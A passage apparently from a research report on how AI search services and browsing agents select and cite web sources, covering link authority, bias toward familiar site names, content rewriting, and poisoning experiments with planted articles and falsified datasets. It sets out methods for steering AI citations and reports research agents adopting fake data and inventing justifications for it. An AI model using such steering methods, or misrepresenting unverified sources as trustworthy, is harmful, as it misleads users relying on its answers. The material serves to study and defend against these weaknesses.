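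Low overlap with Google is weak evidence against the influence of links, because two search engines whose rankings both appear to be influenced by links can disagree just as much. Grossman and colleagues compared Google with Bing on 100 queries, using a measure that gives more weight to agreement near the top of the list, and the two scored 0.14. On the full set of queries, Google Search scored 0.23 with AI Overviews and 0.21 with Gemini.

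The domains that AI services share with traditional search engines are most often at the top of the search engine's results. Zhang and colleagues looked at the domains that both returned for the same query. On Bing, 23% of these shared domains ranked first, and on Google 15% did. If they had been spread evenly over ten places, 10% would have ranked first. Link-based ranking could explain this, but the first result may also just be the most relevant one.

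### The puzzle of ChatGPT

The overlap figures for ChatGPT seem to conflict with the evidence that it uses scraped Google results. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, recorded the data ChatGPT's website sent to the browser between March and July 2026. They asked GPT-5.3 Instant 80 questions, 20 times each, and repeated this with GPT-5.5 Instant. A typical run retrieved 19 to 23 main pages and cited about six. Google's first five pages of results for the same questions contained only 6% to 9% of the pages that ChatGPT cited and 23% to 26% of the hosts.

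The models reword users' questions before searching, which explains some of this. In the runs where Jiang and colleagues could see the searches, neither model ever used the user's exact words. For questions in Chinese, more than two-thirds of the runs searched only in English. Google's results for the original question are therefore the wrong list to compare the cited pages with.

Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, entered ChatGPT's rewritten queries into Google and Bing. Of the pages ChatGPT retrieved, 97% weren't in Google's top 50 for any of those queries, and 99% weren't in Bing's top 30. But about half of the pages came from sites that appeared in Google's top 50.

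However, Chen and Koudas used OpenAI's programming interface and a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, whereas the labels pointing to scraped Google results came from ChatGPT's website. Jiang and colleagues found that the pages the programming interface retrieved included only about 23% of those the website cited. The interface may rely more on OpenAI's own index, in which case both findings could be right.

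The result for Gemini is harder to explain this way, because Google says that Gemini uses Google Search for grounding. But 93% of the pages it cited were missing from Google's top 50 for its own queries. That would make sense if the pages came from FastSearch rather than Google's full ranking.

### A few large sites and a long tail

Link-based ranking tends to favour a few well-connected hosts, so some audits have measured how concentrated the citations are. The usual measure is the Gini index, which is 0 if every domain gets the same number of citations and approaches 1 if a few domains get nearly all of them.

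Zhang and colleagues calculated a concentration index of 0.89 for Bing, 0.87 for Google, and between 0.76 and 0.86 for the AI services. Only Gemini and Grok differed significantly from both search engines. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) reports an average of 0.715 for four AI services on commercial questions in early 2026. Google AI Mode had the highest index, at 0.782, and Perplexity the lowest, at 0.671. The index depends on the choice of questions and the number of citations, so figures from different audits aren't directly comparable.

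*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) compared 61,212 references in 7,583 overviews with the ordinary results on the same pages. The references were less concentrated than the ordinary results and came from sites with higher credibility scores. The ten most cited hosts supplied 29.7% of the references. For questions about American politicians, Grossman and colleagues found slightly lower credibility in AI Overviews, where 11.4% of the rated sources had medium or low ratings, compared with 10.6% in Google Search.

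A few sites also dominate citations in languages other than English. Żatuchin (2026), in *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands*, audited answers about 128 brands in 13 languages. In the main Nordic and Baltic part of the data, 18% of the 21,033 cited domains received 80% of the citations, and Wikipedia was the most cited domain in 11 of 12 languages. Local sites can still be cited heavily on particular subjects. In the Polish data, four recruitment sites together received 637 citations, more than twice as many as Polish Wikipedia. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) also found that AI platforms repeatedly cite a small set of domains.

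The concentration of citations on a few sites is weak evidence about links. Wikipedia has an enormous number of incoming links, but it also has a page on almost every topic, and either could explain why AI services cite it so often.

The domains cited least often are more useful for judging whether AI search tools will cite an obscure site. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment in *Synthetic Sources?*. The 25 most-cited domains received 23.8% of all citations, but 59.1% of the domains appeared only once.

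Allaham and Diakopoulos then ran the text of 19,154 cited pages through a program that detects AI-generated writing. It classified about 16% of them as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. The true figures may well be higher, because the detector missed 31% of articles when tested on sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated text.

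Only 2.9% of the AI-generated pages came from the 25 most-cited domains, so a page doesn't need to be on a leading site for an AI service to cite it. Copilot's high share suggests that Bing's ranking does little to keep AI-generated pages out. But the audit didn't measure links, and an AI-generated page isn't necessarily spam. Some of these pages could be on the blogs of well-linked companies.

### Surfer's near-zero correlations

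*We Analyzed 5 Million AI Citations* (Hardwick, 2026) looks like the audit most damaging to the idea that links matter, and it did use link scores. Surfer, which sells content-optimization software, collected three months of answers to 20,000 prompts from AI Mode, AI Overviews, ChatGPT and Perplexity. The answers cited about 5 million different pages. The audit compared how often sources appeared against their domains' PageRank and harmonic centrality, both from Common Crawl, and against Surfer's Domain Score, which also draws on links.

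The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings. A value of 1 means the rankings are in the same order, −1 means they are in opposite orders, and 0 means there is no consistent relationship.

| Link score | AI Mode | AI Overviews | ChatGPT | Perplexity | All four together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PageRank | −0.073 | −0.065 | −0.070 | −0.047 | −0.065 |
| Harmonic centrality | −0.010 | −0.017 | +0.026 | −0.012 | +0.010 |
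| Domain Score | −0.060 | −0.053 | −0.064 | −0.027 | −0.051 |

Surfer sorted the sources into 20 groups by how often they appeared and sampled evenly from each, so that a few very common sources wouldn't dominate. Hardwick says the results were similar without this step. When Surfer removed the strongest 5% of domains, the combined correlations moved even closer to zero.

Hardwick concludes that domain authority has no meaningful effect on a site's chances of being cited, and that content probably matters more. He then demonstrates Surfer's tool for writing content, so the company has an obvious interest in that conclusion. The bigger problem is that every page in the data had already been cited, so the data can't show what set those pages apart from the ones that no AI service cited.

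An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 4,000 pages could answer a set of questions, with 1,000 in each of the groups below. The search index retrieves a page if it has many links or is well written. The model then ignores links and cites well-written pages three times as often as ordinary ones.

| Links | Text | Does the index retrieve it? | Citations per page |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
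| Many | Good | Yes | 6 |
| Many | Ordinary | Yes | 2 |
| Few | Good | Yes | 6 |
| Few | Ordinary | No | 0 |

Across all 4,000 pages, those with many links average 4 citations, compared with 3 for those with few. Links help because without them, 1,000 ordinary pages would have no chance of appearing in the results.

If we leave out the pages with no citations, as Surfer did, the pages with many links still average 4 citations, but those with few links now average 6. Links then seem to reduce citations, because the only poorly linked pages left are the well-written ones.

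Hardwick suggests that AI services may deliberately demote the strongest domains, which would explain the slightly negative correlations. But in the example, the correlation is negative without any demotion. A correlation near zero among cited pages is compatible with a large effect of links, though this doesn't prove that there is such an effect in Surfer's data.

The largest differences in Surfer's data are also hard to interpret. Among blog posts, the correlation with harmonic centrality was +0.162 for AI Mode and −0.226 for AI Overviews, though both are Google products. Surfer's data scientist couldn't explain this. Hardwick gives no margins of error, so the difference could be noise.

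### Separating retrieval from citation

In *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?*, Moore and Dunne (2026) analysed about 2 million AI citations in answers to questions about business software. Both work for Discovered Labs, a company that monitors AI citations for its clients. They report that "domain authority" was one of the two strongest predictors of how often AI services cite a page, but they define a domain's authority as the average number of AI citations its pages receive, so the result contains no information about links. It means that pages on frequently cited sites tend to be cited frequently, whatever the reason.

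Chen and Koudas used real link scores and came closest to separating the stages. Every day from June 24 to September 21, 2026, they sent 651 questions about US home internet service to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity through the companies' APIs. The answers contained 396,188 citations.

The researchers first compared whole websites, using five measures of authority, including Common Crawl's PageRank and harmonic centrality. An increase of one standard deviation (a typical difference between sites) in any of these measures was associated with 21% to 30% more citations. Among sites with the same number of cited pages, however, higher authority was associated with 5% to 8% fewer citations. Sites with high authority had more cited pages, but they didn't get more citations per page.

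Neither comparison isolates the effect of links. The first probably overstates it, because sites with high authority often have more pages that could match a question. The second probably understates it. If links help a site get more of its pages retrieved, comparing only sites with equal numbers of cited pages removes that benefit, much as leaving out the uncited pages did in the invented example.

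Chen and Koudas next compared pages on the same website, to hold the site's overall reputation constant. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of websites linking to a page was associated with 22.7% more citations. The figure was 33.7% for Gemini but only 3.7% for ChatGPT. In a second set of questions, about software for architecture and construction firms, more links to the page were associated with 16.3% more citations, while the authority of the whole website made almost no difference.

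These figures don't prove that the links came first. The researchers counted the links after collecting the citations, and an AI answer may have introduced a page to people who then linked to it. Useful pages may also attract both links and citations.

Finally, Chen and Koudas sent the questions again and recorded every page that ChatGPT retrieved, including those it didn't cite. It retrieved an average of 26 pages per question and cited three. All 22,315 pages it cited were among those its searches had returned, so a page had to appear in the search results to be cited.

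This gave them the comparison that Surfer's data lacked. They report that links to a page were associated with whether the search retrieved it, mostly for Gemini. But links made no significant difference to which of the retrieved pages ChatGPT cited. The odds of a citation changed by a factor of 0.97 to 1.07, where 1 means no effect.

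## How models and browsing agents choose among the pages they find

In Chen and Koudas's data, links made no significant difference to which retrieved pages ChatGPT cited, most likely because the model never receives them. A search tool typically gives a model each result's title, web address, some of its text and sometimes a date, but not PageRank or any other link score.

In an experiment reported in *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026), each query by an agent returned up to ten results, each with a title, some content and a URL. The agent then picked from the list or searched again.

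Links can still influence which pages a model chooses by affecting the order in which they are listed. If a search engine ranks well-linked pages higher and the model favours pages listed first, those pages benefit even though the model receives no information about their links. In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) found that moving a source up the list was significantly more effective than most methods of rewriting its text. But this effect must have been small for ChatGPT in Chen and Koudas's data, because better-linked pages didn't receive more of the citations.

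### Relevance and marks of credibility

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models disputed questions such as "is aspartame linked to cancer", along with two paragraphs from real web pages that supported opposite answers. A paragraph's win rate was the share of its pairings in which the model gave the answer that paragraph supported.

The researchers then had a language model edit the paragraphs and measured how the win rates changed. Adding scientific references, more information or a more objective tone made little difference or lowered the win rate. Adding a sentence saying that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially. These models mostly responded to how closely a text matched the question, whereas human readers tend to treat references and a neutral tone as signs of credibility.

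The models tested are now old (they included GPT-4 and Llama 2). For all of them except GPT-4, paragraphs closer in meaning to the question won more often. Wan and colleagues also left out web addresses and dates, so the experiment tested signs of credibility within the text but not the reputation of the site that published it.

### The name attached to the text

More recent experiments keep the text the same and change the name attached to it. Song and colleagues gave twelve models 4,822 requests for products, hotels and academic papers. They compared only items that met the same requirements, and rotated each list so that every item appeared in every position. Every model preferred some sites and avoided others, and these preferences were mostly the same across models. All twelve preferred Walmart, ten preferred Booking.com, and half avoided Expedia.

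The researchers tested whether the name itself mattered by taking pairs of equally suitable items, one from a preferred site and one from an avoided site, and swapping the sources shown. The table gives the resulting gap for five of the models, in percentage points, calculated as the share of choices that went to items labelled with a preferred site minus the share for items labelled with an avoided one.

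| Model | Products | Hotels | Academic papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 27.0 | 20.1 | 14.1 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 38.5 | 13.3 | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 26.5 | 11.8 | 9.7 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 64.7 | 14.9 | 21.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32.5 | 5.9 | 8.8 |

If a model always picks one of the two items, a gap of 27 points means it picks the one with the preferred label about 64% of the time, and a gap of 64.7 points means it does so about 82% of the time. The gap was positive for all twelve models in all three categories, though Gemini's figure for hotels isn't statistically significant.

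Models can also choose a worse product because it carries the name of a site they prefer. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the model chose only one. The typical model chose the worse item 68% of the time when that item came from a preferred site and the better one came from an avoided site. It chose the worse item 19% of the time when it had no clear preference between the sites, and 2% of the time when the better item came from the preferred site and the worse one from the avoided site.

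A shop's name matters more when the product description leaves out relevant information. Some requests set a price limit, but the descriptions didn't mention price, and models justified choosing a preferred shop on the grounds that it usually had low prices. Adding the same acceptable price to both descriptions reduced the preferred shop's share by 2.8 to 28.3 points, depending on the model.

News outlets' names have a similar effect. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, had models choose among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles about each of 3,855 news events. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers put those outlets' names on right-leaning articles, the models still tended to choose the articles with those names.

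In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) invented both the sources and the facts, so that the reputations and politics of real outlets would not affect the results. They showed 13 open-weight models two tables with conflicting values for a fictional person, place or product, and asked which value was right. They measured how much the probability of an answer changed when they named a source for each table. For example, a change from 50% without sources to 60% with them was an effect of 10 percentage points.

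Overall, the models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and both to private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. These preferences varied in strength. In Gemma-3-4B, one of the smaller models, a government agency's name added 29.6 points against a table with no source, but only 3.4 against one attributed to a social media user.

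Models are also influenced by how information reaches them. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that the same false claim changed models' answers more when its source seemed more credible, and that results from a lookup tool were particularly influential. Most models changed their answers nearly as much when a user merely reported the tool's result. A planted page that appears as a search result may therefore benefit from the model's trust in the search tool, as well as from any trust in the page's own site.

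Telling models to ignore names doesn't help much. Khan and colleagues instructed them not to favour any outlet, which barely reduced the preference and sometimes increased it. Song and colleagues told shopping agents that a product's web address had nothing to do with its price, which changed the preferred shop's share by about one point. Telling the agents that the other shop was usually cheap lowered that share by 7 to 23 points, but this replaces one assumption about the shops with another.

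### Whether this is a learned form of authority

A model's preference for familiar names works much like host reputation in a search engine. The model doesn't read a link score, but it could have inherited this preference indirectly if links helped determine which sites it learned to favor.

The evidence for this is thin. Khan and colleagues searched ten collections of training text to check whether models prefer outlets that appear more often alongside the phrase "journalistic standards". The models ranked Fox News low and CNN and the BBC high, even though Fox News appeared with the phrase more often, so frequency alone doesn't explain the preference. Whether the context of each mention was favourable might explain it, but the researchers leave the cause open.

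Song and colleagues showed that a model can learn to prefer one shop over another without any links. They invented pairs of online shops and trained three small models to choose the better of two products. One shop's name appeared on the better product in 80% of the training examples. The models then chose that shop's products 70% to 75% of the time, even when both products were equally good. When the shop had the better product in only 20% of the examples, the models chose it 24% to 29% of the time. When it had the better product in half the examples, the models developed no preference.

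The models' preferences also differ from what a site-wide link score would produce. Half the models avoided Expedia, one of the world's best-known travel sites. In Khan and colleagues' tests, models chose papers labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the subject was health but 19% of the time when it was computer vision, although the journal's site would have the same link score in both cases. A better test would compare models' preferences with Common Crawl's published link scores across thousands of sites.

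Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Generative Engine Optimization* that AI search strongly favours independent media and review sites over companies' own pages. This preference makes space on the favoured sites more valuable to spammers. Buying a respected publication's expired domain could help them even more in AI search than in ordinary search, because they would get the publication's name as well as its links.

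An impostor may not need a source's real domain to gain a model's trust. Khan and colleagues found that models generally treat a source's name, web address and social media handle alike when they look similar, but can fail to connect them when they don't. For example, GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name, but only 53% of the time under its handle, @apfactcheck. The researchers warn that a model that judges sources by how their names look could also trust an imitation, though they didn't test any imitations.

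### How much wording alone can do

Generative engine optimization began with a study by Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues, first released in 2023. The study is still the source of the claim that rewriting a page can raise its visibility by "up to 40%". According to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for each query, rewrote one of them, and calculated the share of the answer's words that came from it, giving more weight to words near the start.

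The shares of the five sources always add up to 100%. Before rewriting, the chosen source had 19.3%. Adding quotations raised its share to 27.2%, which is the well-known 40% relative increase. Adding statistics raised it to 25.2%, and adding citations to 24.6%. Repeating keywords, an old search-engine trick, lowered it to 17.7%.

Because the shares have a fixed total, the other four sources must lose what the rewritten one gains. If all five add quotations, their average share is still 20%. In their own tests, Puerto and colleagues found that gains shrank as more sources adopted the methods, and that most of the methods were largely ineffective.

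The original study also guaranteed that the model would read the page. On the web, the chance of a citation is the chance that a search retrieves the page multiplied by the chance that the model then cites it. Suppose a page turns up for 5% of relevant questions and the model cites it in 10% of those cases:

Original page: 5% × 10% = 0.5%

Rewritten, with 40% more citations when retrieved: 5% × 14% = 0.7%

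Not rewritten, but retrieved twice as often: 10% × 10% = 1%

Rewritten, but retrieved for only 3% of questions: 3% × 14% = 0.42%

The last case can happen in practice. Martinez reports that rewriting a page to attract citations can make a search less likely to retrieve it. Across 45 studies, he found good evidence that changing a page can affect how a model uses it after retrieval. He found no technique that had a stable effect on whether a search would find the page, over time and across services.

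Automated rewriting seems to work better than fixed rules such as "add statistics". *E-GEO* (2025) tested fifteen handmade rules on 13,746 shopping queries and found that a program that repeatedly improved its own rewriting instructions beat all fifteen. The resulting style worked across products and five AI systems.

In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) then tried this kind of rewriting on commercial chatbots. They created 80 fictional brands, each with an original product page and five rewritten versions on a public website. The specifications were identical, and the prices differed by no more than 0.2% from a base price. They gave ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini the addresses of all six pages and asked for a ranking. They also gave the text directly to other models, including Claude.

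The table shows how often four of the six versions came first. With no preference, each would do so about 17% of the time.

| Version of the page | ChatGPT | Grok | Gemini | Claude (text only) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 2.5% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 44.9% |
| Added statistics | 10.0% | 11.3% | 5.0% | 1.3% |
| E-GEO's rewriting | 5.0% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 41.0% |
| CORE | 76.3% | 67.5% | 66.3% | 2.6% |

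CORE repeatedly revises a page, using a model's rankings as feedback. Its last rounds of revision used ChatGPT's rankings, which gave it an advantage with ChatGPT. But it did nearly as well with Grok and Gemini, so its success didn't come only from fitting the text to one chatbot. Claude ranked it last on average, so a page that wins with most models can do badly with another.

The simpler rewrites rarely came first, partly because they were competing with CORE. On ChatGPT, they all had a better average rank than the original, but some of that improvement came from invented facts. A program that checked the descriptions against the specifications found unsupported numbers in all 80 descriptions with added statistics, but in only one of CORE's.

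The order of the addresses also affected the rankings. ChatGPT ranked CORE first 73.8% of the time when its page was last on the list, and 93.8% of the time when its page was at the top. Gemini's results were more erratic. With equal prices, it ranked CORE first 82.5% of the time when the order was random, but less than 30% of the time when the order was fixed, whether CORE's page was at the top or the bottom. Position can't explain that difference, so a single set of Gemini rankings isn't very reliable.

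Wording can therefore have a large effect on live chatbots, at least when a user supplies the pages and all the brands are unknown. The experiment didn't test whether a chatbot would find the pages through its own search, or whether CORE would beat a name that models already prefer.

### A browsing agent's loop

A browsing agent writes a query, looks through the results, opens some of them, and decides whether to follow a link, search again or stop. Each step depends on what the agent has read so far, so a planted page that it reads early on can affect every later step.

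The first query determines which pages the agent can choose from. The agent then decides which to open based on little more than titles, addresses and short extracts, so a familiar name probably helps a page most at this point. In Song and colleagues' experiment, showing models the addresses of the results accounted for more than 80% of the effect of revealing the sources for nine of eleven models.

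Links matter again once the agent opens a page, because it follows them to reach other pages. Unlike the random surfer in PageRank's formula, a browsing agent reads the links and picks the one that seems most useful. If it is looking for a product's warranty terms, it will probably follow the link labelled "warranty terms", however many other links the page has.

A spammer would therefore want relevant links on pages that agents often read, such as forum threads, product comparisons and lists of resources. One such link could bring many agents to the target page, even if it adds almost nothing to that page's PageRank. Even a thousand farm pages would bring none if they never appear in search results, because no agent will open them. The search engine's spam filters offer less protection here, since the engine may never have ranked the target page or even stored it in its index.

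Kong and colleagues' experiment suggests that the route to a page can matter. In one version, they gave the chatbots only a brand's main page, from which they had to open the product pages. CORE's share of first places fell from 76.3% to 46.3% on ChatGPT but rose slightly on Grok, from 67.5% to 71.3%. The researchers don't explain the difference. ChatGPT may have read less of each product page when it had to find the pages itself.

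The pages an agent reads also affect what it searches for next. Suppose a planted page about back pain mentions a treatment with an invented name. A search for that name hits a data void, and the spammer may have written every result. If so, reading more of them makes the agent more confident without giving it any independent evidence.

An agent has to decide when it has read enough. Song and colleagues' agents stopped searching once they found suitable items, so they could not correct their choice using an honest page that would have appeared only after another query.

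### When several planted pages agree

A careful agent can check a claim against other pages, but this works only if the pages are independent. Suppose each of three unrelated sites has a 10% chance of making the same mistake. The chance that all three make it is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

If one person wrote all three pages, the chance is still 10%, because the second and third pages add no information.

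Schuster and colleagues' experiment suggests that models are bad at making this distinction. The models saw a government agency's table once and a conflicting table from social media twice. When each copy of the social media table came from a different user, the models' preference shifted toward it by an average of 33.9 points, and they all preferred it to the government's table. When both copies came from the same user, the shift was still 30.0 points. When the social media table appeared only once, with both users named above it, the shift was only 6.2 points and the models still preferred the government's table.

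The models were therefore responding mainly to repeated text, and much less to how many people it came from. Asking them to assess the sources' credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original preference. Further training worked better. In Gemma-3-4B, combining it with a prompt about credibility reduced the effect of repetition from 33.2 to 7.2 points.

These models had to choose an answer without reasoning first, and none had more than 72 billion parameters. The repeated tables were exact copies, which a search engine would probably remove. A model that can reason at length might notice that three pages share an author, but a spammer can easily have a language model write the same claim in three different ways.

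The link graph could help a model recognize spam networks, as it helps Common Crawl's staff. A model that reads three pages from such a network gets three addresses and three texts that agree, but it normally can't look up how the sites are connected. TrustRank could lower the whole network's score, but that helps the model only if the search index has applied something similar.

### Poisoned datasets on public platforms

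*Distributed Denial of Science* (Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) tested what research agents do when they find false data on a public platform. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three companies have since released newer models.

The researchers chose five subjects, including hiring discrimination, the safety of driverless cars, and immigration and fertility in Europe. For each, they took a real dataset and made two falsified versions that supported opposite conclusions. They placed one version at a time on GitHub, Hugging Face, Kaggle or the Open Science Framework, with a misleading description. They made the files visible only to the agents, to keep false data off the open web. The attack used no hidden instructions to the agents.

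A different member of the team wrote the research requests, which asked for a study of the subject without mentioning any dataset. Three agents, five subjects, two false conclusions, three versions of each request and five repetitions made 450 runs.

The agents downloaded the false dataset in 84% of runs. Its findings reached the final report without caveats in 49.6% of runs, and with caveats or partial doubts in another 9.8%. The rate without caveats was 62.0% for Gemini, 55.3% for Claude and 31.3% for Codex. The two opposite conclusions succeeded about equally often, so the agents' prior views alone don't explain the results.

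Agents flagged a problem with the data in only 6% of runs, and usually attributed it to a mistake. Some invented reasons to trust the false data. One agent falsely described the dataset as part of a pre-registered study, meaning one whose plan was published in advance. In other runs, agents criticised the genuine dataset and accepted the false one.

More demanding requests led to fewer false conclusions, which appeared in 26.7% of reports when the request asked for a critical analysis and 61.3% when it was a single sentence. With the more demanding request, agents were less likely to download the false dataset and more likely to drop it because it didn't suit their chosen method. The rate at which they detected the falsification hardly changed, at 6.0% for the critical analysis and 3.3% for the one-sentence request.

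Gyevnár and colleagues ran another 450 tests with two defences. One told the agent to act as an honest, rigorous and critical scientist. The other added an audit of each dataset: the agent looked for papers that cited it, checked its popularity, searched for statistical oddities, compared it with related datasets and considered whether someone had manipulated it.

| Instructions | Used the false data | False findings in the report, with or without caveats | Flagged the data |
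| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple request | 86.0% | 77.3% | 8.0% |
| Act as a rigorous scientist | 80.7% | 55.3% | 30.7% |
| Rigorous scientist plus audit | 40.0% | 8.7% | 77.3% |

False findings still appeared without any caveat in 16.7% of reports with the scientist instruction alone, and in none with the audit. The general instruction to be rigorous therefore helped somewhat, but the specific checks helped far more. However, the audit rejected genuine datasets in three runs (2%) because they contained real statistical anomalies.

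Comparison with related datasets was the check most strongly associated with a high risk rating, followed by looking for statistical oddities. However, each agent was given only one false dataset among genuine ones. An attacker who published several false datasets that agreed would weaken the most useful check, and the experiment didn't measure by how much.

The popularity check relies on downloads and stars, which, like links, act as votes of trust. Gyevnár and colleagues point out that fake accounts can produce these votes. On three of the four platforms, even the owner's own downloads count. Download and star counts can also affect which datasets appear first in a search, so an agent that relies on them can have the same weakness as a search engine that counts links, even if it doesn't use a link score.

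## Experiments that publish invented content and watch for citations

Audits of cited pages can't easily show why an AI service chose a page, because popular sites differ from obscure ones in many ways. An experimenter can avoid this problem by inventing something, publishing pages about it and then asking AI services about it. Nobody else has written about the invention, so any details of it in an answer must have come from the planted pages. Publishing similar text on different sites also tests how much the site matters.

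*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* provides the most detailed evidence. A team at Fudan University released the paper in October 2026 and is due to present it at the NDSS security conference in March 2027.

### What ten AI services cite, and who can post there

In March 2026, the researchers asked ten AI services 120 questions in Chinese and English about products, technical documentation, news and opinions. Four of the services (ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok and Perplexity) mainly draw on the English-language web, and the other six (Doubao, DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen, Wenxin and Yuanbao) are Chinese. The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 domains.

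The 20 most-cited domains supplied 70.8% of the citations on Wenxin, Baidu's chatbot, but only 20.5% on DeepSeek. Reddit was the most-cited domain on Google AI and Grok, YouTube on Perplexity, and Wikipedia on ChatGPT. On average, two services shared about seven of their top 20 domains.

Links can't explain all of these preferences. Wenxin's most-cited domain was Baijiahao, a publishing platform that Baidu owns. It supplied 20% of Wenxin's citations and none of any other service's. All of Baidu's domains received 24.4% of Wenxin's citations, 13.7 times their share on the other services. Doubao similarly favoured the domains of its owner, ByteDance, by a factor of 13.5. If a general link score explained these citations, other services should have cited the same domains more often too.

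On average, 8.2 of each service's ten most-cited domains accepted posts from ordinary users. In April, the researchers tested how hard it was to post on 22 such sites by trying to open three accounts on each and publish up to 20 harmless posts per account. On 15 sites, they rated the barriers to both opening an account and posting as low or medium. On 18, posts went up within minutes or without any visible review.

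Medium, GitHub and LinkedIn required only an email address from new users. Reddit was harder to post on because it required karma and its communities moderated strictly and deleted posts. Toutiao, a ByteDance news site, required at least 1,000 followers. Still, a spammer can publish on most of these sites for free.

### An invented protocol, an opinion and a keyboard

For each AI service, the researchers picked the most-cited site they could post on. Some services had the same site, so the researchers ended up with nine. They published three articles on each, 27 in all.

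One article described the "Cactus Gravity Protocol" and cited an imaginary institute's finding that it reduced cavitation (the formation of bubbles) in fuel tanks by 94.7%. Another discussed whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years and cited an invented report that AI already completes 91.3% of their tasks. The third promoted a nonexistent keyboard that supposedly reduced wrist pressure by 62.3%. These names and numbers served as markers, and the researchers checked beforehand that neither the AI services nor ordinary web searches returned them.

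Over the next seven days, they collected 1,004 answers to questions about the three topics. Of these, 176 (17.5%) cited a planted article and 75 (7.5%) repeated a marker.

The invented protocol did much better than the other topics. Eight of the ten services cited an article about it within the seven days. The table counts each service's answers only from the day it first cited an article on the topic.

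| Topic | Services that cited it | Answers citing an article | Answers repeating a marker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented protocol | 8 of 10 | 129 of 205 (62.9%) | 66 of 205 (32.2%) |
| Opinion about programmers | 3 of 10 | 16 of 85 (18.8%) | 3 of 85 (3.5%) |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 31 of 85 (36.5%) | 4 of 85 (4.7%) |

The 62.9% is how often services cited the articles after their first citation, so it excludes earlier days and the two services that never cited the protocol, DeepSeek and Qwen. If the 1,004 answers were split evenly among the topics, about 39% of all answers about the protocol cited an article, compared with 9% for the keyboard and 5% for the opinion. ChatGPT, Google AI and Grok cited only the protocol.

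Some answers cited an article without repeating its claims. Once Perplexity had found the protocol, it cited an article in 13 of 35 answers but never repeated a marker. Doubao repeated a marker in 23 of 35 answers.

The keyboard was as new to the web as the protocol, so novelty alone can't explain the protocol's success. The questions probably made the difference. A search for the Cactus Gravity Protocol can find little except the planted articles, but a question about which keyboard to buy can lead to thousands of pages about real ones. The opinion article had to compete with years of discussion about AI and programming jobs. The researchers note that the topic, the competition and the purpose of the questions all changed together, so they can't isolate one cause.

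They then tried ten more invented topics, including a late-night soy milk stall, a temporary bookstore and a theme park. They posted one article about each on Sohu (a Chinese news portal), YouTube and CSDN (a Chinese site for programmers), the sites that had worked best in the first experiment. Of 2,100 answers collected over seven days, 680 (32.4%) cited an article and 604 (28.8%) contained a marker. An imaginary photography project did best, with citations in 58.1% of answers. Nine of the ten topics produced at least one citation or marker. The exception was a scented storage box, apparently because the services misread its name.

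The 32.4% includes every answer, so it is comparable to the 17.5%, not the 62.9%. The 32.4% is higher partly because the researchers used the most effective sites and tested only subjects they had invented. They avoided health, finance, politics and public safety for ethical reasons, and most of their topics had little competition, whereas a spammer promoting a real loan or medicine would face far more.

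Removing a planted article didn't immediately stop AI services from citing it. The researchers deleted all 27 original articles after 11 days, but Doubao was still citing the protocol four days later, when they stopped checking.

### Similar articles on different sites

The test most relevant to link authority used five little-visited travel destinations. The researchers published two articles about each, one on a site that AI services had often cited in March and one on a site they had rarely or never cited. The two articles had the same structure and length and went up at the same time, but contained different markers. The researchers then asked all ten services the same five questions about the destination.

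The article on the often-cited site appeared first in all five pairs. If the choice of site made no difference and each pair were a coin toss, the chance of this would be

(1/2)⁵ = 1/32 ≈ 3%

The researchers then added articles to the rarely cited sites to see how many it would take to get a citation or marker into an answer. The best of these sites, which AI services had cited three times in the March survey, needed 20 articles. The worst, a self-hosted WordPress site, got no citation within a week even with 40.

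Adding articles to a favoured site brought more citations, but with diminishing returns, unlike adding pages to a link farm. In a separate test on Sohu, one article received 24 citations across the ten services, and 20 articles received 128, or 6.4 each. The comparison is approximate because the researchers used a different invented product for each number of articles.

These results look like an effect of host reputation. The articles were new, so they had hardly any time to attract links. An article on an often-cited site could benefit from the site's standing, much as Google presumes that a new page matches the quality of its domain. A site-wide link score would produce the same pattern, because it would be high for an established portal and near zero for a new WordPress site, even after the new site published 40 articles.

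However, the experiment can't separate the effect of links from other possible causes. Crawlers visit large publishing sites constantly but may take weeks to discover a new site, and an AI service can't cite a page that isn't in its index. A service may also favour a site because they share an owner, or because its model has learned to prefer the site's name. The researchers chose the sites by how often AI services had cited them, not by their links, so the test shows only that sites cited in March were likely to be cited again.

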